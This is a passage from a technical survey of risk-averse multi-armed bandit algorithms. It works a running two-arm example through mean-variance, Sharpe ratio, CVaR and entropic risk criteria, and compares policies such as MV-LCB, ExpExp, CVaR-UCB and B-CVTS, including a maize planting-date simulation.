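The product p × gap is the loss from playing the worse arm and has the same form as mean regret. The remainder, p(1 − p)d², is the exploration risk, the variability that the policy adds to its rewards by moving between arms with different means. It is zero if the policy stays with one arm or the means are equal, and largest when the policy divides its pulls evenly. With more than two arms, exploration risk is the variance of the arms' means, each weighted by its share of the pulls.

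In the running example d is 0.2, so exploration risk cannot exceed 0.01 per round, while each pull of the risky arm adds 6.64 to the regret at ρ = 10. Exploration risk becomes the larger part of the regret only if ρ is within about 0.2 of 43.2, where the gap is smaller than d² = 0.04. It matters for arms that have very different means but almost the same mean-variance.

### When two arms tie

Suppose that ρ = 0 and there are two arms, one that always gives a reward of 0 and one that always gives a reward of 1. Neither arm varies, so a player who cares only about variance could choose either and stay with it. But MV-LCB's variance estimates are zero for both arms, so its index depends only on the margin, and it plays whichever arm it has pulled less often. Its rewards therefore alternate between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/4.

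For any two deterministic arms at ρ = 0, the regret is d²/4 per round, however long the policy plays. Sani and colleagues point out that the same can happen at other values of ρ, since arms with different means can always have variances that make their scores equal. At ρ = 43.2, the risky and steady arms have equal scores, and a policy that divides its pulls between them has a regret of 0.01 per round.

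UCB1 does not have this problem, because playing either of two arms with the same mean adds no mean regret. MV-LCB uses its pulls trying to distinguish arms that are equally good, and its index does not account for the variability this causes.

### Exploring first and then committing

The remedy that Sani and colleagues propose is a simpler policy, ExpExp. It plays all K arms equally often for a fixed number of rounds, τ, then picks the arm with the lowest estimated mean-variance and plays it until the end. A longer exploration phase makes a wrong choice less likely but adds exploration risk. Their proof limits the expected regret per round to

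2τ/T + K^(3/2)/√τ.

The value of τ that minimizes this sum is K(T/4)^(2/3), which gives a regret of at most 3K/T^(1/3). This bound holds for any set of arms, including tied ones, so regret per round shrinks as the horizon grows. The paper's main theorem has different constants, with τ = K(T/14)^(2/3) and a bound of 2K/T^(1/3).

On a fixed problem with a clear best arm, MV-LCB has the better guarantee. With two arms, its expected regret per round is at most of order ln T / T, which falls much faster than 1/T^(1/3). But in the running example, this advantage takes a very long time to appear. The table compares the policies over 10,000 rounds with ρ = 10. The figures for UCB1 and MV-LCB again use true values instead of estimates, and ExpExp explores for 368 rounds.

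| | UCB1 | MV-LCB | ExpExp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls of the risky arm | 6,550 | 3,760 | 630 |
| Expected number of −8 payoffs | 655 | 376 | 63 |
| Mean regret | 690 | 1,250 | 1,870 |
| Total mean-variance regret | 43,600 | 25,100 | 4,200 |

MV-LCB does poorly because its margin has to cover any distribution between 0 and 1. It would overtake ExpExp only after more than 200 million rounds. But ExpExp's results differ widely between runs, which its average doesn't show. In most runs, the policy pulls the risky arm 184 times and then never again. In about one run in twenty, the −8 payoff appears so rarely during exploration that the risky arm looks better, and the policy plays it in every remaining round.

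Sani and colleagues tested both policies in simulations, averaging over 500 runs. They first ran MV-LCB at ρ = 0 on two arms with normally distributed rewards, with means of 1.0 and 0.5 and variances of 0.05 and 0.25. The regret from playing the worse arm and the exploration risk both fell towards zero at the same rate, as the theory predicts.

They then looked for the worst case with two arms. One had a mean fixed at 1.5, and they varied its variance between 0 and 0.25. The other had a variance fixed at 0.25, and they varied its mean between 0.4 and 1.5. For each policy and horizon, they kept the combination with the highest regret. ExpExp's worst-case regret per round kept falling as the horizon grew, while MV-LCB's levelled off. In further tests with 15 arms, MV-LCB did better when most gaps were large, but ExpExp eventually did better at some values of ρ when more arms had similar scores.

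### What mean-variance costs in the worst case

Vakili and Zhao proved that no policy can improve on ExpExp's order of regret in the worst case. They measure cumulative regret, which is T times the regret per round, so the bound for ExpExp becomes T^(2/3). For a fixed problem with a clear best arm, they proved that the lowest possible order is ln T and that a variant of MV-LCB attains it. The original analysis of MV-LCB had shown only √T. The growth rates, apart from constants, compare as follows.

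| | Regret in the mean | Regret in mean-variance |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed problem, cumulative | ln T | ln T |
| Worst case, cumulative | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Worst case, per round | 1/T^(1/2) | 1/T^(1/3) |

At 10,000 rounds, √T is 100 and T^(2/3) is about 460. At a million rounds, they are 1,000 and 10,000, so the relative increase in regret from this form of protection grows with the number of rounds, though only on the hardest problems.

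The extra regret comes from exploration risk. The proof for ρ = 0 uses one arm with a mean of 3/4 and another that returns 1 with a probability slightly above or slightly below 1/4, and otherwise 0. Which side of 1/4 the probability falls on determines which arm has the lower variance, while the difference d between the means stays at about 1/2. Identifying the lower-variance arm takes about 1/gap² pulls, where gap is the difference between the variances. Each exploratory pull adds about d² to the cumulative regret, however small the gap is, so exploration adds about d²/gap² in total. A policy that does not explore may play the worse arm in all T rounds, which adds gap × T. The two amounts are about equal when the gap is about 1/T^(1/3), and both are then of order T^(2/3).

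When only the mean counts, an exploratory pull adds no more regret than the gap between that arm's mean and the best arm's, which keeps worst-case regret down to order √T. Penalising variability makes the worst case harder because the regret from testing an arm stays large even when the choice between arms hardly matters.

On a fixed problem, exploration risk raises the regret by only a constant factor. Each pull of a worse arm adds about gap + d² to the regret instead of the gap alone, or 6.68 instead of 6.64 in the running example at ρ = 10. The ln T lower bound applies to arms whose distributions belong to a family with one unknown parameter, as did the original bound by Lai and Robbins. Vakili and Zhao measure regret against the best policy that knows every distribution. They give an example in which such a policy beats any single arm by switching between arms, but this benchmark doesn't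 change any of the growth rates.

MV-DSEE, the policy that attains the worst-case order, explores in some rounds and plays the arm that currently looks best in the others. It needs about T^(2/3) exploration rounds for the worst case but only slightly more than ln T for a fixed problem. Vakili and Zhao left open whether one policy could achieve both rates without changing its settings, as some UCB policies do for the mean.

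### Charging for the variance of decisions

A player may care about the risk in each round and not about fluctuations over the whole run. In a clinical trial, the patient in round t faces two kinds of uncertainty: the treatment may or may not work, and earlier results will decide which treatment the patient gets. Vakili, Boukouvalas and Zhao (2019), in *Decision Variance in Risk-Averse Online Learning*, include both. With two arms, a policy that plays the worse arm in round t with probability q adds

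q × gap + q(1 − q)d²

to the regret in that round. The formula resembles the earlier one, but q is a probability taken over all possible runs, while p was the share of pulls within one run. Committing to an arm therefore no longer guarantees low regret. If early luck decides with even odds which arm the policy commits to, every later round adds d²/4 for the variance of the decision.

On a fixed problem with a clear best arm, regret can grow as slowly as ln T. But Vakili and colleagues give a lower bound of T/(4e), about 0.09T, on the worst-case regret of any policy, even one that sees both arms' payoffs in every round. Their argument uses two arms whose means differ by 1 but whose mean-variance gap is of order 1/√T, too small to tell reliably from T observations which arm is better.

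MV-LCB has linear regret whenever the arms nearly tie. A second policy in the paper, CB-AE, works in stages, playing all the remaining arms equally often and dropping an arm once the data rule it out. Its choices depend less on chance, and it had lower regret than MV-LCB in simulations with four arms over 10,000 rounds. But it also has linear regret when the gap between arms is about 1/√T, because which arm it drops then depends on chance.

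The linear bound describes policies that follow the data closely, but its proof does not cover every policy. A policy that always plays the same arm has no decision variance, and on the two problems in the proof it loses at most about 0.23√T. At 10,000 rounds that is 23, while the supposed minimum, T/(4e), is 920. This policy does badly on other problems, but a more flexible one that still strongly favours a default arm can avoid linear regret. Suppose a player who sees both payoffs keeps to the default arm and plays the other in round t only if its estimated lead exceeds 1/t^(1/4). Whatever the true lead, chance affects the choice only around the time when this falling threshold passes it, which lasts at most about T^(3/4) rounds. Staying too long with the default arm also adds at most about T^(3/4) to the regret. With bounded rewards, the worst-case regret is therefore of order T^(3/4),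 up to logarithmic factors, which is less than T/(4e) for long horizons.

### Thompson sampling and the Sharpe ratio

Thompson sampling explores by drawing at random instead of adding a bonus. For each arm, the policy draws a mean and a variance from a probability distribution based on the data so far, then plays the arm whose draws give the best score. The draws for a seldom-tried arm vary widely, so it sometimes scores best. Hu, Charpentier and colleagues (2022), in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem Under the Mean-Variance Setting*, credit Zhu and Tan with showing in 2020 that the policy's mean-variance regret is of order ln T / T per round when rewards are normally distributed or take only the values 0 and 1.

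Shah, Khurshid and Ghatak (2025), in *Order Optimal Regret Bounds for Sharpe Ratio Optimization under Thompson Sampling*, replace the difference between variance and mean with a ratio. The Sharpe ratio, a common measure in finance, divides an investment's average return by the standard deviation of its returns. Their version divides by the variance and scores an arm by

mean / (L₀ + ρ × variance),

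where L₀ is a small positive constant that prevents division by values near zero. A higher score is better, and a larger ρ now means more caution. With L₀ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the risky arm scores 0.11 and the steady arm 1.74. The steady arm stays ahead unless ρ is below 0.003.

The ratio is unreliable when arms lose money on average. If every payoff in the example is 2 lower, the means are −1 and −1.2 and the variances are unchanged. The risky arm then wins, with a score of −0.11 against −2.61 for the steady arm. Dividing a negative mean by a larger variance brings the score closer to zero, which makes variability an advantage. The mean-variance score does not have this problem, because lowering every payoff by the same amount does not change how it ranks the arms.

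SRTS, the policy of Shah and colleagues, assumes normally distributed rewards and draws a mean and a variance for each arm in every round. They report that its cumulative regret grows as ln T and that no reasonable policy can achieve a lower order. This order matches the results for mean-variance, but the proof relies on a lemma that bounds the variance of an arm's pull count by T/2 under any policy. The lemma is false in general, because a policy that observes one reward and then commits to one of two arms with equal probability has a variance of about T²/4. The logarithmic rate may still be right for SRTS, whose pull counts could vary much less, but that needs a separate proof.

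### Dependent arms and investment tests

The first analysis of mean-variance bandits assumed that the arms' rewards were independent and bounded. Investments break both assumptions. For example, rewards are not independent when one piece of news moves many prices at once. RALCB, the policy of Hu and colleagues, allows the rewards in a round to depend on each other and to be unbounded, provided that extreme values are as rare as under a normal distribution. It also works without a horizon set in advance. Over T rounds, its expected regret per round is at most of order ln T / T.

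RALCB works when the arms' rewards are correlated, but it does not benefit from the correlation, because the player sees only one arm's reward in each round and cannot observe how the rewards vary together. When Hu and colleagues varied the correlation between arms from −0.5 to 1, cumulative regret stayed the same.

Hu and colleagues also compared RALCB with MV-LCB on 15 arms with normally distributed rewards. In one run of 30,000 rounds at ρ = 0, RALCB pulled the best arm 27,443 times and MV-LCB pulled it 4,363 times. Much of this difference comes from the width of the margins. They gave MV-LCB a margin about 2.8 times as wide as in its original paper. RALCB's own guarantee requires an even wider margin for these arms, but RALCB could not have concentrated its pulls so heavily with that margin, so it must have used a much narrower one. The test is better evidence that narrow margins work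 well in practice than that one policy is better than the other.

Hu and colleagues also compared RALCB with a UCB policy and an equal division of the money, using historical prices. One test used weekly data on 30 large American stocks from 1996 to 2021, and the other used daily data on 22 funds from 2006 to 2022, most of which each track one sector of the market.

| | UCB | RALCB | Equal shares |
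|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks: cumulative wealth | 2.36 | 7.50 | 7.35 |
| Stocks: largest fall from a peak | 92% | 74% | 30% |
| Funds: cumulative wealth | 2.56 | 4.86 | 3.76 |
| Funds: largest fall from a peak | 66% | 42% | 56% |

RALCB ended with more wealth than UCB in both tests and had smaller falls. In the stock test, however, dividing the money equally among the stocks gave almost the same wealth with far smaller losses along the way, because RALCB puts all its money into one stock at a time. No policy limited to one arm per round can reduce variability as much as spreading money across investments does. Each test also follows a single stretch of history, so luck may explain a good part of the result. Hu and colleagues present the tests only as an illustration, since an investor can see every price and doesn't need to buy a stock to learn its return.

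Cuonzo and Deliu include a mean-variance version of UCB1 among the policies in their own portfolio study. It plays the arm with the highest value of

ρ × estimated mean − (1 − ρ) × estimated standard deviation,

plus the usual exploration bonus, with ρ between 0 and 1. Because it uses the standard deviation, doubling every payoff leaves the ranking of the arms unchanged. In the running example, this score favors the steady arm whenever ρ is below 0.92. Cuonzo and Deliu's own method replaces UCB1's confidence bounds with prediction intervals for future rewards. They report that combining it with a model of changing market conditions led to higher returns relative to risk. Such changes are a problem for all the policies in this section, which assume that each arm's distribution stays fixed.

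### When variability is good news

Variance counts a payoff above the mean as heavily as one equally far below it. Sani and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and note that in finance people usually regard only the downside as risk.

A third arm that pays 0 with probability 0.9 and +10 with probability 0.1 has mean 1.0 and variance 9, the same as the risky arm, so the two have equal mean-variance scores at every ρ. But the new arm never makes a loss, while the risky arm loses 8 with probability 0.1. A loss weight distinguishes them. If losses count double, the new arm scores 1.0 and the risky arm 0.2.

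A mean-variance policy can even reject an arm that is never worse than the alternative. An arm that always returns 0 has a mean-variance of 0, and the arm with the chance of +10 has 9 − ρ. When ρ is below 9, the arm that always returns 0 has the lower score, so the policy chooses it.

The objection matters little when payoffs are normally distributed, since the mean and the variance then determine the probability of a loss of any size. It also doesn't matter in the choice between the risky and the steady arm, because the rare payoff of −8 accounts for 90 per cent of the risky arm's variance. It matters for arms with occasional large gains, which a mean-variance policy penalises as heavily as arms with occasional large losses. The alternatives that Sani and colleagues suggest include conditional value at risk, which averages only an arm's worst outcomes.

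## Judging arms by their worst outcomes: conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 0.05 it averages the worst 5 per cent, and at α = 1 it is the ordinary mean, so a smaller α means more caution. Unlike the variance, CVaR never penalises an arm for unusually high rewards.

### Value at risk and CVaR

Value at risk (VaR) is the threshold that separates an arm's worst outcomes from the rest. At level α, it is the lowest reward x such that the arm pays x or less with probability at least α. In the running example at α = 0.2, VaR is +2 for the risky arm and +1 for the steady arm, because both arms pay their usual amount in nine rounds out of ten. The risky arm therefore ranks first by VaR, and would even if its loss were 8,000 instead of 8.

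CVaR corrects this by averaging everything in the worst fraction. A general formula is

CVaR = highest value, over all x, of x − (average shortfall below x) / α,

where the shortfall is zero when the reward is at least x. The highest value occurs when x is the VaR. For the risky arm at α = 0.2, x is 2 and the reward falls short by 10 with probability 0.1. The average shortfall is 1, which gives 2 − 1/0.2 = −3. Half of the worst fifth of outcomes are payoffs of −8 and half are payoffs of +2, and their average is also −3.

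| α | Risky arm | Steady arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −8 | −1 |
| 0.2 | −3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

For α ≥ 0.1, the risky arm's score is 2 − 1/α and the steady arm's is 1 − 0.2/α. The two are equal at α = 0.8, and the steady arm's is higher at every lower α. A policy with α = 0.9 still settles on the risky arm, as does a policy with a loss weight below 9/7.

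CVaR needs no reference point, since adding 8 to every payoff adds 8 to both scores. Doubling every payoff doubles both scores, so the same α gives the same choice whatever the size of the stakes or the units. This is not true of the risk tolerance ρ in the mean-variance score.

CVaR also separates the risky arm from the arm with a one-in-ten chance of +10 and otherwise 0, which mean-variance ranks equally. At α = 0.2, that arm scores 0 and the risky arm scores −3. But at any α up to 0.9, a policy based only on CVaR ranks the arm with the chance of +10 no higher than an arm that always pays 0, because both have a CVaR of 0. This would still be true if the +10 were raised to a million.

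### How many samples inform the estimate

To estimate CVaR, a policy sorts an arm's N past rewards and averages the lowest αN of them. With α = 0.05 and 200 pulls, the average uses only ten rewards.

The running example shows that this need not make learning slower. If a share s of the risky arm's payoffs so far are −8, its estimated mean is 2 − 10s. Its estimated CVaR at α = 0.2 is 2 − 50s as long as s is at most 0.2, so an error in s shifts the CVaR estimate five times as much as the mean estimate. However, the gap between the arms is fifteen times as large, at 3 instead of 0.2. The standard error of the risky arm's score therefore falls to the size of the gap after about 25 pulls of that arm with CVaR, compared with 225 with the mean. CVaR is hard to learn when the arms differ little in their worst outcomes, or when α is so small that the policy has seen hardly any outcomes from the worst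 α share.

The simplest way to allow for the error is a wider exploration bonus. Baudry, Gautron and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits*, write out the U-UCB rule, a special case of a general framework by Cassel and others. It plays the arm with the highest value of

estimated CVaR + (b / α) √(C ln t / 2N),

where b is the width of the reward range and C is a constant slightly above 2. At α = 0.05 the bonus is 20 times as wide as at α = 1, and an arm needs 400 times as many pulls to bring it down to the same size.

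This is more cautious than necessary. Rewards fall below the VaR in at most a fraction α of pulls, so the shortfalls have a variance of at most αb². The CVaR estimate divides the average shortfall by α, which gives a standard error of at most b / √(αN). At α = 0.05, the number of pulls needed for a given accuracy then rises by a factor of about 20, consistent with about one in 20 samples entering the average.

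An earlier policy, Brown-UCB, had a bonus proportional to 1/√α, but Baudry and colleagues found that its derivation used bounds for losses where it needed bounds for rewards. Their correction restored the factor 1/α. In reinforcement learning, where actions also change the situation the learner faces next, *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (2026) proves that the main term of worst-case CVaR regret can be proportional to 1/√α for any distribution of returns. This matches a known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Smaller terms in the bound still contain 1/α, so the improvement appears only over long horizons.

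### An early attempt: MaRaB

Galichet, Sebag and Teytaud (2013), in *Exploration vs Exploitation vs Safety*, proposed one of the first bandit policies based on CVaR. Their motivation was energy management, where a policy that experiments badly may have to buy expensive power to cover a shortage. MaRaB (multi-armed risk-aware bandit) plays the arm with the highest value of

estimated CVaR − C √(ln(αt) / αN),

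with αt and αN rounded up to whole numbers. The margin has a minus sign although a higher CVaR is better, so MaRaB is pessimistic about arms it has seldom tried. Galichet and colleagues acknowledge that an arm with poor early rewards may never get another trial, which is the same weakness as in the pessimistic policy described earlier.

Their proof covers a simpler policy called MIN, which MaRaB approaches as α and C go to zero. MIN plays the arm whose lowest reward so far is highest. The lowest of N rewards can approach an arm's true minimum quickly. If the density of rewards near the minimum is at least A, the chance that the lowest reward exceeds that minimum by more than ε is at most e^(−NAε). The corresponding bound for an average contains ε² instead of ε, so it is much weaker when ε is small.

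Galichet and colleagues showed that MIN's mean regret grows only logarithmically if the arm with the highest minimum also has the highest mean. In that case, guarding against losses doesn't lower the average reward in the long run. They note that otherwise, avoiding losses and maximizing the mean reward are likely to conflict.

The running example violates this assumption. MIN plays the risky arm until the first −8, which takes ten pulls on average, and then plays the steady arm forever, so it loses 8 exactly once. Its CVaR regret at α = 0.2 is only about 30, while its mean regret is almost 2,000 after 10,000 rounds.

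MIN's low CVaR regret depends on the particular payoffs. Suppose the steady arm also paid −9 once in a thousand rounds. Its CVaR at α = 0.2 would fall only from 0 to −0.05, but the first −9 would make MIN switch to the risky arm, whose minimum is −8, and never switch back.

Galichet and colleagues also compared the mean regret of MaRaB and UCB, which most later work on CVaR does not report. They generated 1,000 problems with 20 arms and ran each policy for 2,000 and for 4,000 rounds. UCB with a tuned exploration constant had the lowest mean regret overall. MaRaB with α = 0.2 had somewhat more, and the difference did not seem to grow with the horizon. A test on 20 strategies for managing a battery gave a similar result, and MaRaB's lowest rewards were slightly higher than UCB's.

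The tuned constants left both policies with little margin, so the test mainly compares ranking arms by their average reward with ranking them by the average of their lowest fifth of rewards. UCB performed best with a constant of 0.001, compared with √2 for UCB1 in the same form, and MaRaB's constant was 0.000001.

### CVaR-UCB: optimism about the whole distribution

Tamkin, Keramati, Dann and Brunskill proposed CVaR-UCB in 2019. Like UCB1, it is optimistic, but it applies the optimism to the distribution of rewards before computing the score. *Distributionally-Aware Exploration for CVaR Bandits* (Liang, 2021) sets out the method and its proof.

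In each round the policy starts from every arm's past rewards and computes the fraction

ε = √(ln(√2 T) / N).

The policy uses the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, as W-UCB does, to choose ε, a reliable limit on the error in an arm's observed reward frequencies. For each arm, it replaces the lowest fraction ε of the rewards with the highest possible reward and computes the CVaR of the altered rewards. It then plays the arm with the highest resulting CVaR.

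Suppose the horizon is 10,000 and 10 per cent of the risky arm's payoffs have been −8. After 400 pulls, ε is 0.155, which is more than 0.1, so the policy replaces every −8 with +2 and the arm's optimistic CVaR is 2. After 1,500 pulls, ε is 0.08, so −8 still makes up 2 per cent of the payoffs after the replacement. The optimistic CVaR at α = 0.2 is then 2 − 50 × 0.02 = 1.

Liang gives the guarantee that each worse arm adds at most

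4b² ln(√2 T) / (α² × gap)

to CVaR regret, plus three times the gap. At α = 1 this has the same form as the guarantee for UCB1. In the worst case, regret is at most of order (b/α) √(KT ln T) with K arms. The running example at α = 0.2 has a bound of about 3,300 ln(√2 T), which exceeds the largest possible regret at 10,000 rounds.

The estimates below are for 10,000 rounds at α = 0.2 and, as before, use true frequencies in place of observed ones. The U-UCB figures use C = 2.

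| | UCB1 | U-UCB | CVaR-UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls of the risky arm | 6,550 | 1,090 | 2,130 |
| Expected number of −8 payoffs | 655 | 109 | 213 |
| Mean regret | 690 | 1,780 | 1,570 |
| CVaR regret | 19,700 | 3,260 | 6,390 |

Both protected policies cut the number of severe losses sharply, and both have more than twice the mean regret of UCB1. But CVaR-UCB gives little protection at the start, because an optimistic policy, even with a cautious score, has to incur an arm's losses to estimate how bad its worst outcomes are. The steady arm's optimistic CVaR drops to 1 after about 15 pulls, since most of its payoffs are +1, while the risky arm's stays above 1 until that arm has had about 1,500 pulls. The policy therefore spends nearly all of the first 1,500 rounds on the risky arm and incurs about 150 losses of 8, compared with about 86 for UCB1 in the same period.

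U-UCB does better here because its bonus depends only on the number of pulls, so the steady arm gets as large a bonus as the risky one after the same number of pulls. This advantage is specific to the example. Tamkin and colleagues found that CVaR-UCB had lower regret than U-UCB in simulations with truncated normal rewards, and Baudry and colleagues found the same in most of their tests.

### B-CVTS: reweighting past rewards at random

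Baudry and colleagues replaced the confidence margin with random draws. Their policy, B-CVTS (bounded CVaR Thompson sampling), needs only α and an upper limit on each arm's rewards. It first adds one artificial reward, equal to the upper limit, to each arm's record. Each round then has these steps.

1. For each arm, draw a random weight for every reward in its record, with all sets of weights that add up to 1 equally likely.
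2. Compute the CVaR of the record under these weights.
3. Play the arm with the highest result and add the new reward to its record.

After ten pulls of the risky arm, with nine payoffs of +2 and one of −8, the record has eleven entries. The weight on −8 averages 1/11 but varies widely from draw to draw. When it is 0.04 or less, the drawn CVaR at α = 0.2 is at least 0, so it matches or beats the steady arm's true score. This happens in about one draw in three. After 100 pulls with ten payoffs of −8, it happens in fewer than one draw in a hundred.

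The artificial reward keeps the policy from abandoning an arm because of unlucky draws. Even if every real reward has been bad, the policy occasionally puts nearly all the weight on the artificial one and tries the arm again. M-CVTS, a companion policy for arms with a known list of possible payoffs, starts with one artificial observation of each payoff.

### The least possible CVaR regret

Baudry and colleagues adapted the Lai-Robbins lower bound to CVaR. It again covers only policies that do not over-specialise, and for these the number of pulls of a worse arm satisfies

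pulls / ln T ≥ 1 / KL(arm, closest rival),

up to an error that vanishes as T grows. The closest rival is the distribution that is hardest to tell from the arm's own among those whose CVaR is at least as high as the best arm's.

In the running example at α = 0.2, the rival to the risky arm pays −8 with probability 0.04 instead of 0.1, which raises its CVaR from −3 to 0. The divergence is 0.0335, so a policy needs about 30 ln T pulls of the risky arm, or 275 at 10,000 rounds. The corresponding CVaR regret is about 820, compared with 6,390 for CVaR-UCB. (MIN stays below this level only because its regret grows linearly on other problems.)

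B-CVTS matches the lower bound for continuous rewards with a known upper limit, and M-CVTS matches it for discrete rewards with known values. They were the first policies proven to match such a bound for CVaR. They can do so because, with random weights, the chance that a worse arm's draw beats the best arm's true score shrinks at nearly the exponential rate set by the divergence. The policies therefore stop testing an arm roughly when the data have ruled out the closest reward distribution that would make it the best arm.

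The improvement was large in simulations. Baudry and colleagues generated 400 problems with 30 arms each and set α = 0.05. The average CVaR regret was:

| Rounds | U-UCB | CVaR-UCB | B-CVTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,150 | 2,016 | 211 |
| 40,000 | 8,493 | 6,894 | 264 |

The regret of the two UCB policies was still growing almost in proportion to the number of rounds. In another test with α = 0.01, where only the worst one in a hundred rewards entered the score, B-CVTS had an average regret of 41 after 10,000 rounds, while the other two had about 500. The standard deviation for B-CVTS was 66 across runs, so its regret was sometimes much higher than its average.

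### Choosing when to plant maize

Baudry and colleagues then tested the policies on a farming decision. A farmer without irrigation has to choose a planting date before knowing the weather, and a smallholder who eats the harvest may care most about the bad years. The researchers used DSSAT, a crop simulator developed over more than 30 years, to generate maize yields on shallow, sandy soil. They treated each planting date as an arm and simulated a million seasons per date, which gave these scores in kilograms per hectare.

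| Planting day | CVaR, α = 0.05 | CVaR, α = 0.2 | CVaR, α = 0.8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0 | 448 | 2,238 | 3,016 |
| 72 | 46 | 627 | 2,570 | 3,273 |
| 87 | 287 | 1,059 | 3,074 | 3,629 |
| 102 | 538 | 1,515 | 3,120 | 3,586 |

Day 87 has the highest mean, and day 102 has the highest CVaR at all three levels. A farmer who switches from day 87 to day 102 loses an average of only 43 kg per season, or about 1 per cent, but raises the average of the worst fifth of seasons by 456 kg, or 43 per cent.

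Over 10,000 simulated seasons and 1,040 runs, the policies had the following average CVaR regret in tonnes per hectare.

| α | U-UCB | CVaR-UCB | B-CVTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,128 | 760 | 192 |
| 0.2 | 4,867 | 1,024 | 202 |
| 0.8 | 1,411 | 888 | 287 |

The test did not include an ordinary UCB policy, but its regret can be estimated from the mean yields. With an upper limit of 10 tonnes, UCB1 would still be dividing its choices among all four dates after 10,000 seasons. Its mean regret would be about 1,400 tonnes, and its CVaR regret at α = 0.2 about 4,400. B-CVTS at α = 0.2 had a CVaR regret of 202 tonnes, which implies a mean regret between about 410 and 540. B-CVTS is therefore better on both criteria at this horizon, because it chooses the two worst dates far less often.

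Protection still adds to mean regret. B-CVTS keeps losing 43 kg per season after it has settled on day 102, so UCB1 would eventually have lower mean regret. Much of the difference between the two policies also comes from how they explore. A Thompson sampling policy for the mean would probably have lower mean regret than either.

When the researchers added three later dates, the conflict disappeared, because the latest, day 147, had the best mean and the best CVaR at every level reported. B-CVTS again had the lowest regret, with 489 tonnes at α = 0.2 compared with 1,795 for CVaR-UCB.

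Farmers rarely know the highest possible yield exactly, so Baudry and colleagues repeated the four-date test with an upper limit of 30 tonnes instead of 10. The regret of B-CVTS hardly changed. They write that CVaR-UCB did much worse with the higher limit, but their tables show almost the same regret as before. The tables are more plausible, because the rewards that CVaR-UCB moves to the upper limit usually fall outside the worst fraction α, whatever the limit.

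No farmer has 10,000 seasons in which to learn, so the researchers intended the policy to search for planting dates in a simulator before anyone tried one in a field. They left open how to account for local soils, weather forecasts and a changing climate.

### A limit on CVaR instead of a score

A policy can also maximise the mean among arms whose CVaR meets a set minimum. If the minimum is −2 at α = 0.2, only the steady arm in the running example qualifies. If it is −4, both arms qualify and the player chooses the risky arm for its higher mean. A small change in the minimum can therefore reverse the choice, but risk doesn't count against an arm that meets it.

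Chang, Zhu and Tan (2020) took this problem from Kagrecha and others and, in *Risk-Constrained Thompson Sampling for Gaussian CVaR Bandits*, designed CVaR-TS, a policy for normally distributed rewards. It uses Thompson sampling to draw a mean and variance for each arm, then computes the arm's CVaR from them. Among the arms whose computed CVaR meets the limit, it plays the one with the best drawn mean. If none does, it plays the arm with the best computed CVaR.

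CVaR is easier to estimate when rewards are normally distributed, because it then equals the mean minus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation (1.40 at α = 0.2 and 2.06 at α = 0.05). The policy can use every reward to estimate the mean and standard deviation, instead of relying on the few rewards in the tail. This advantage depends on the rewards being close to normal. In the crop study, yields often had one peak near zero and another at a good harvest, so a normal distribution would describe the bad years poorly.

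CVaR-TS also uses a faulty formula. Chang and colleagues multiply the mean by a factor that should be 1 but is 19 when the policy considers the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. This factor grows as the tail shrinks, so they concluded that an extremely cautious player behaves like one who cares only about the mean. With the correct formula, the standard deviation matters more as the tail shrinks. Their guarantees therefore apply to a score that gives the mean too much weight.

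### Heavy tails and entropic risk

Most of the guarantees above assume bounded or normally distributed rewards. Financial returns can have heavy tails, with extreme values much more common than under a normal distribution. Policies for such rewards usually need a known limit on how heavy the tails are. Kagrecha and others removed this requirement for finding the best arm when arms are scored by a combination of mean and CVaR. In *Pareto Optimal Risk-Agnostic Distributional Bandits with Heavy-Tail Rewards*, Lee, Kim and colleagues use a distance between whole distributions to build confidence intervals that work for many risk measures at once. They report a policy whose regret matches a lower bound as the horizon grows.

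Another measure, entropic risk, takes every outcome into account but gives large losses exponentially more weight. In a form suitable for rewards, the score is

−(1/β) ln(average of e^(−β × reward)),

where a larger β means more caution. For small β it is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance. In the running example the two arms tie at β = 0.041, and the steady arm is better above that value. Unlike CVaR, the score still rises when an arm's best payoffs improve, but only slightly once β is large. It also depends on the size of the stakes, as mean-variance does, so doubling every payoff halves the β at which the arms tie. Maillard brought a criterion of this family to bandit problems in 2013.

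### An optimality proof for many risk measures

The B-CVTS method also works with scores other than CVaR, since a policy can compute any score from a reweighted record. Chang and Tan proposed this general policy in 2022 as ρ-NPTS, where ρ is the chosen score, but could not prove it optimal. In *Asymptotic Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Risk-Averse Bandits with Sub-Gaussian Rewards*, Chang (2026) proves that it is optimal for continuous risk measures, including CVaR, mean-variance, entropic risk and the Sharpe ratio.

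The proof was difficult because the policy draws one weight for each past reward, so the number of weights keeps growing. The earlier bound on the chance of a misleading draw contained a factor of about N^(N/2), which grows faster than the rest of the bound shrinks. Chang groups the rewards into a fixed number of narrow bins and adds up the weights in each bin. This reduces the factor to a fixed power of N, which the bound's exponential decay outweighs. Moving rewards within a narrow bin hardly changes a continuous score. The policy itself still uses the original rewards, since the bins appear only in the proof.

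For rewards between 0 and 1, the resulting regret matches the lower bound to leading order in ln T. In a test on two arms with α = 0.75, the regret of ρ-NPTS stayed close to the lower bound over 10,000 rounds, while a policy based on confidence bounds explored much more. The theorem requires distributions without point masses, so it does not cover arms with only two possible payoffs, like those in the running example, but M-CVTS covers them for CVaR.

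Chang presents a second version, for sub-Gaussian rewards, as the main result. These rewards have no upper limit, but their extreme values are no more common than under some normal distribution. Because there is no highest possible reward to add as the artificial reward, this version plays each arm once and then reweights only the real rewards.

That change undermines the guarantee for CVaR. Suppose two normal arms have standard deviation 1 and means of 1.5 and 1.0, so that their scores at α = 0.2 are 0.1 and −0.4. If the better arm's first reward is −1.5, every reweighting of that single reward gives a score of −1.5. The other arm's drawn score settles near −0.4, and the chance that it ever falls below −1.5 shrinks exponentially with each pull. With some positive probability the policy never returns to the better arm, so its expected regret grows linearly with T. The bounded version avoids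 this because its artificial reward always leaves the better arm a chance of another trial.

### CVaR of the learner's own regret

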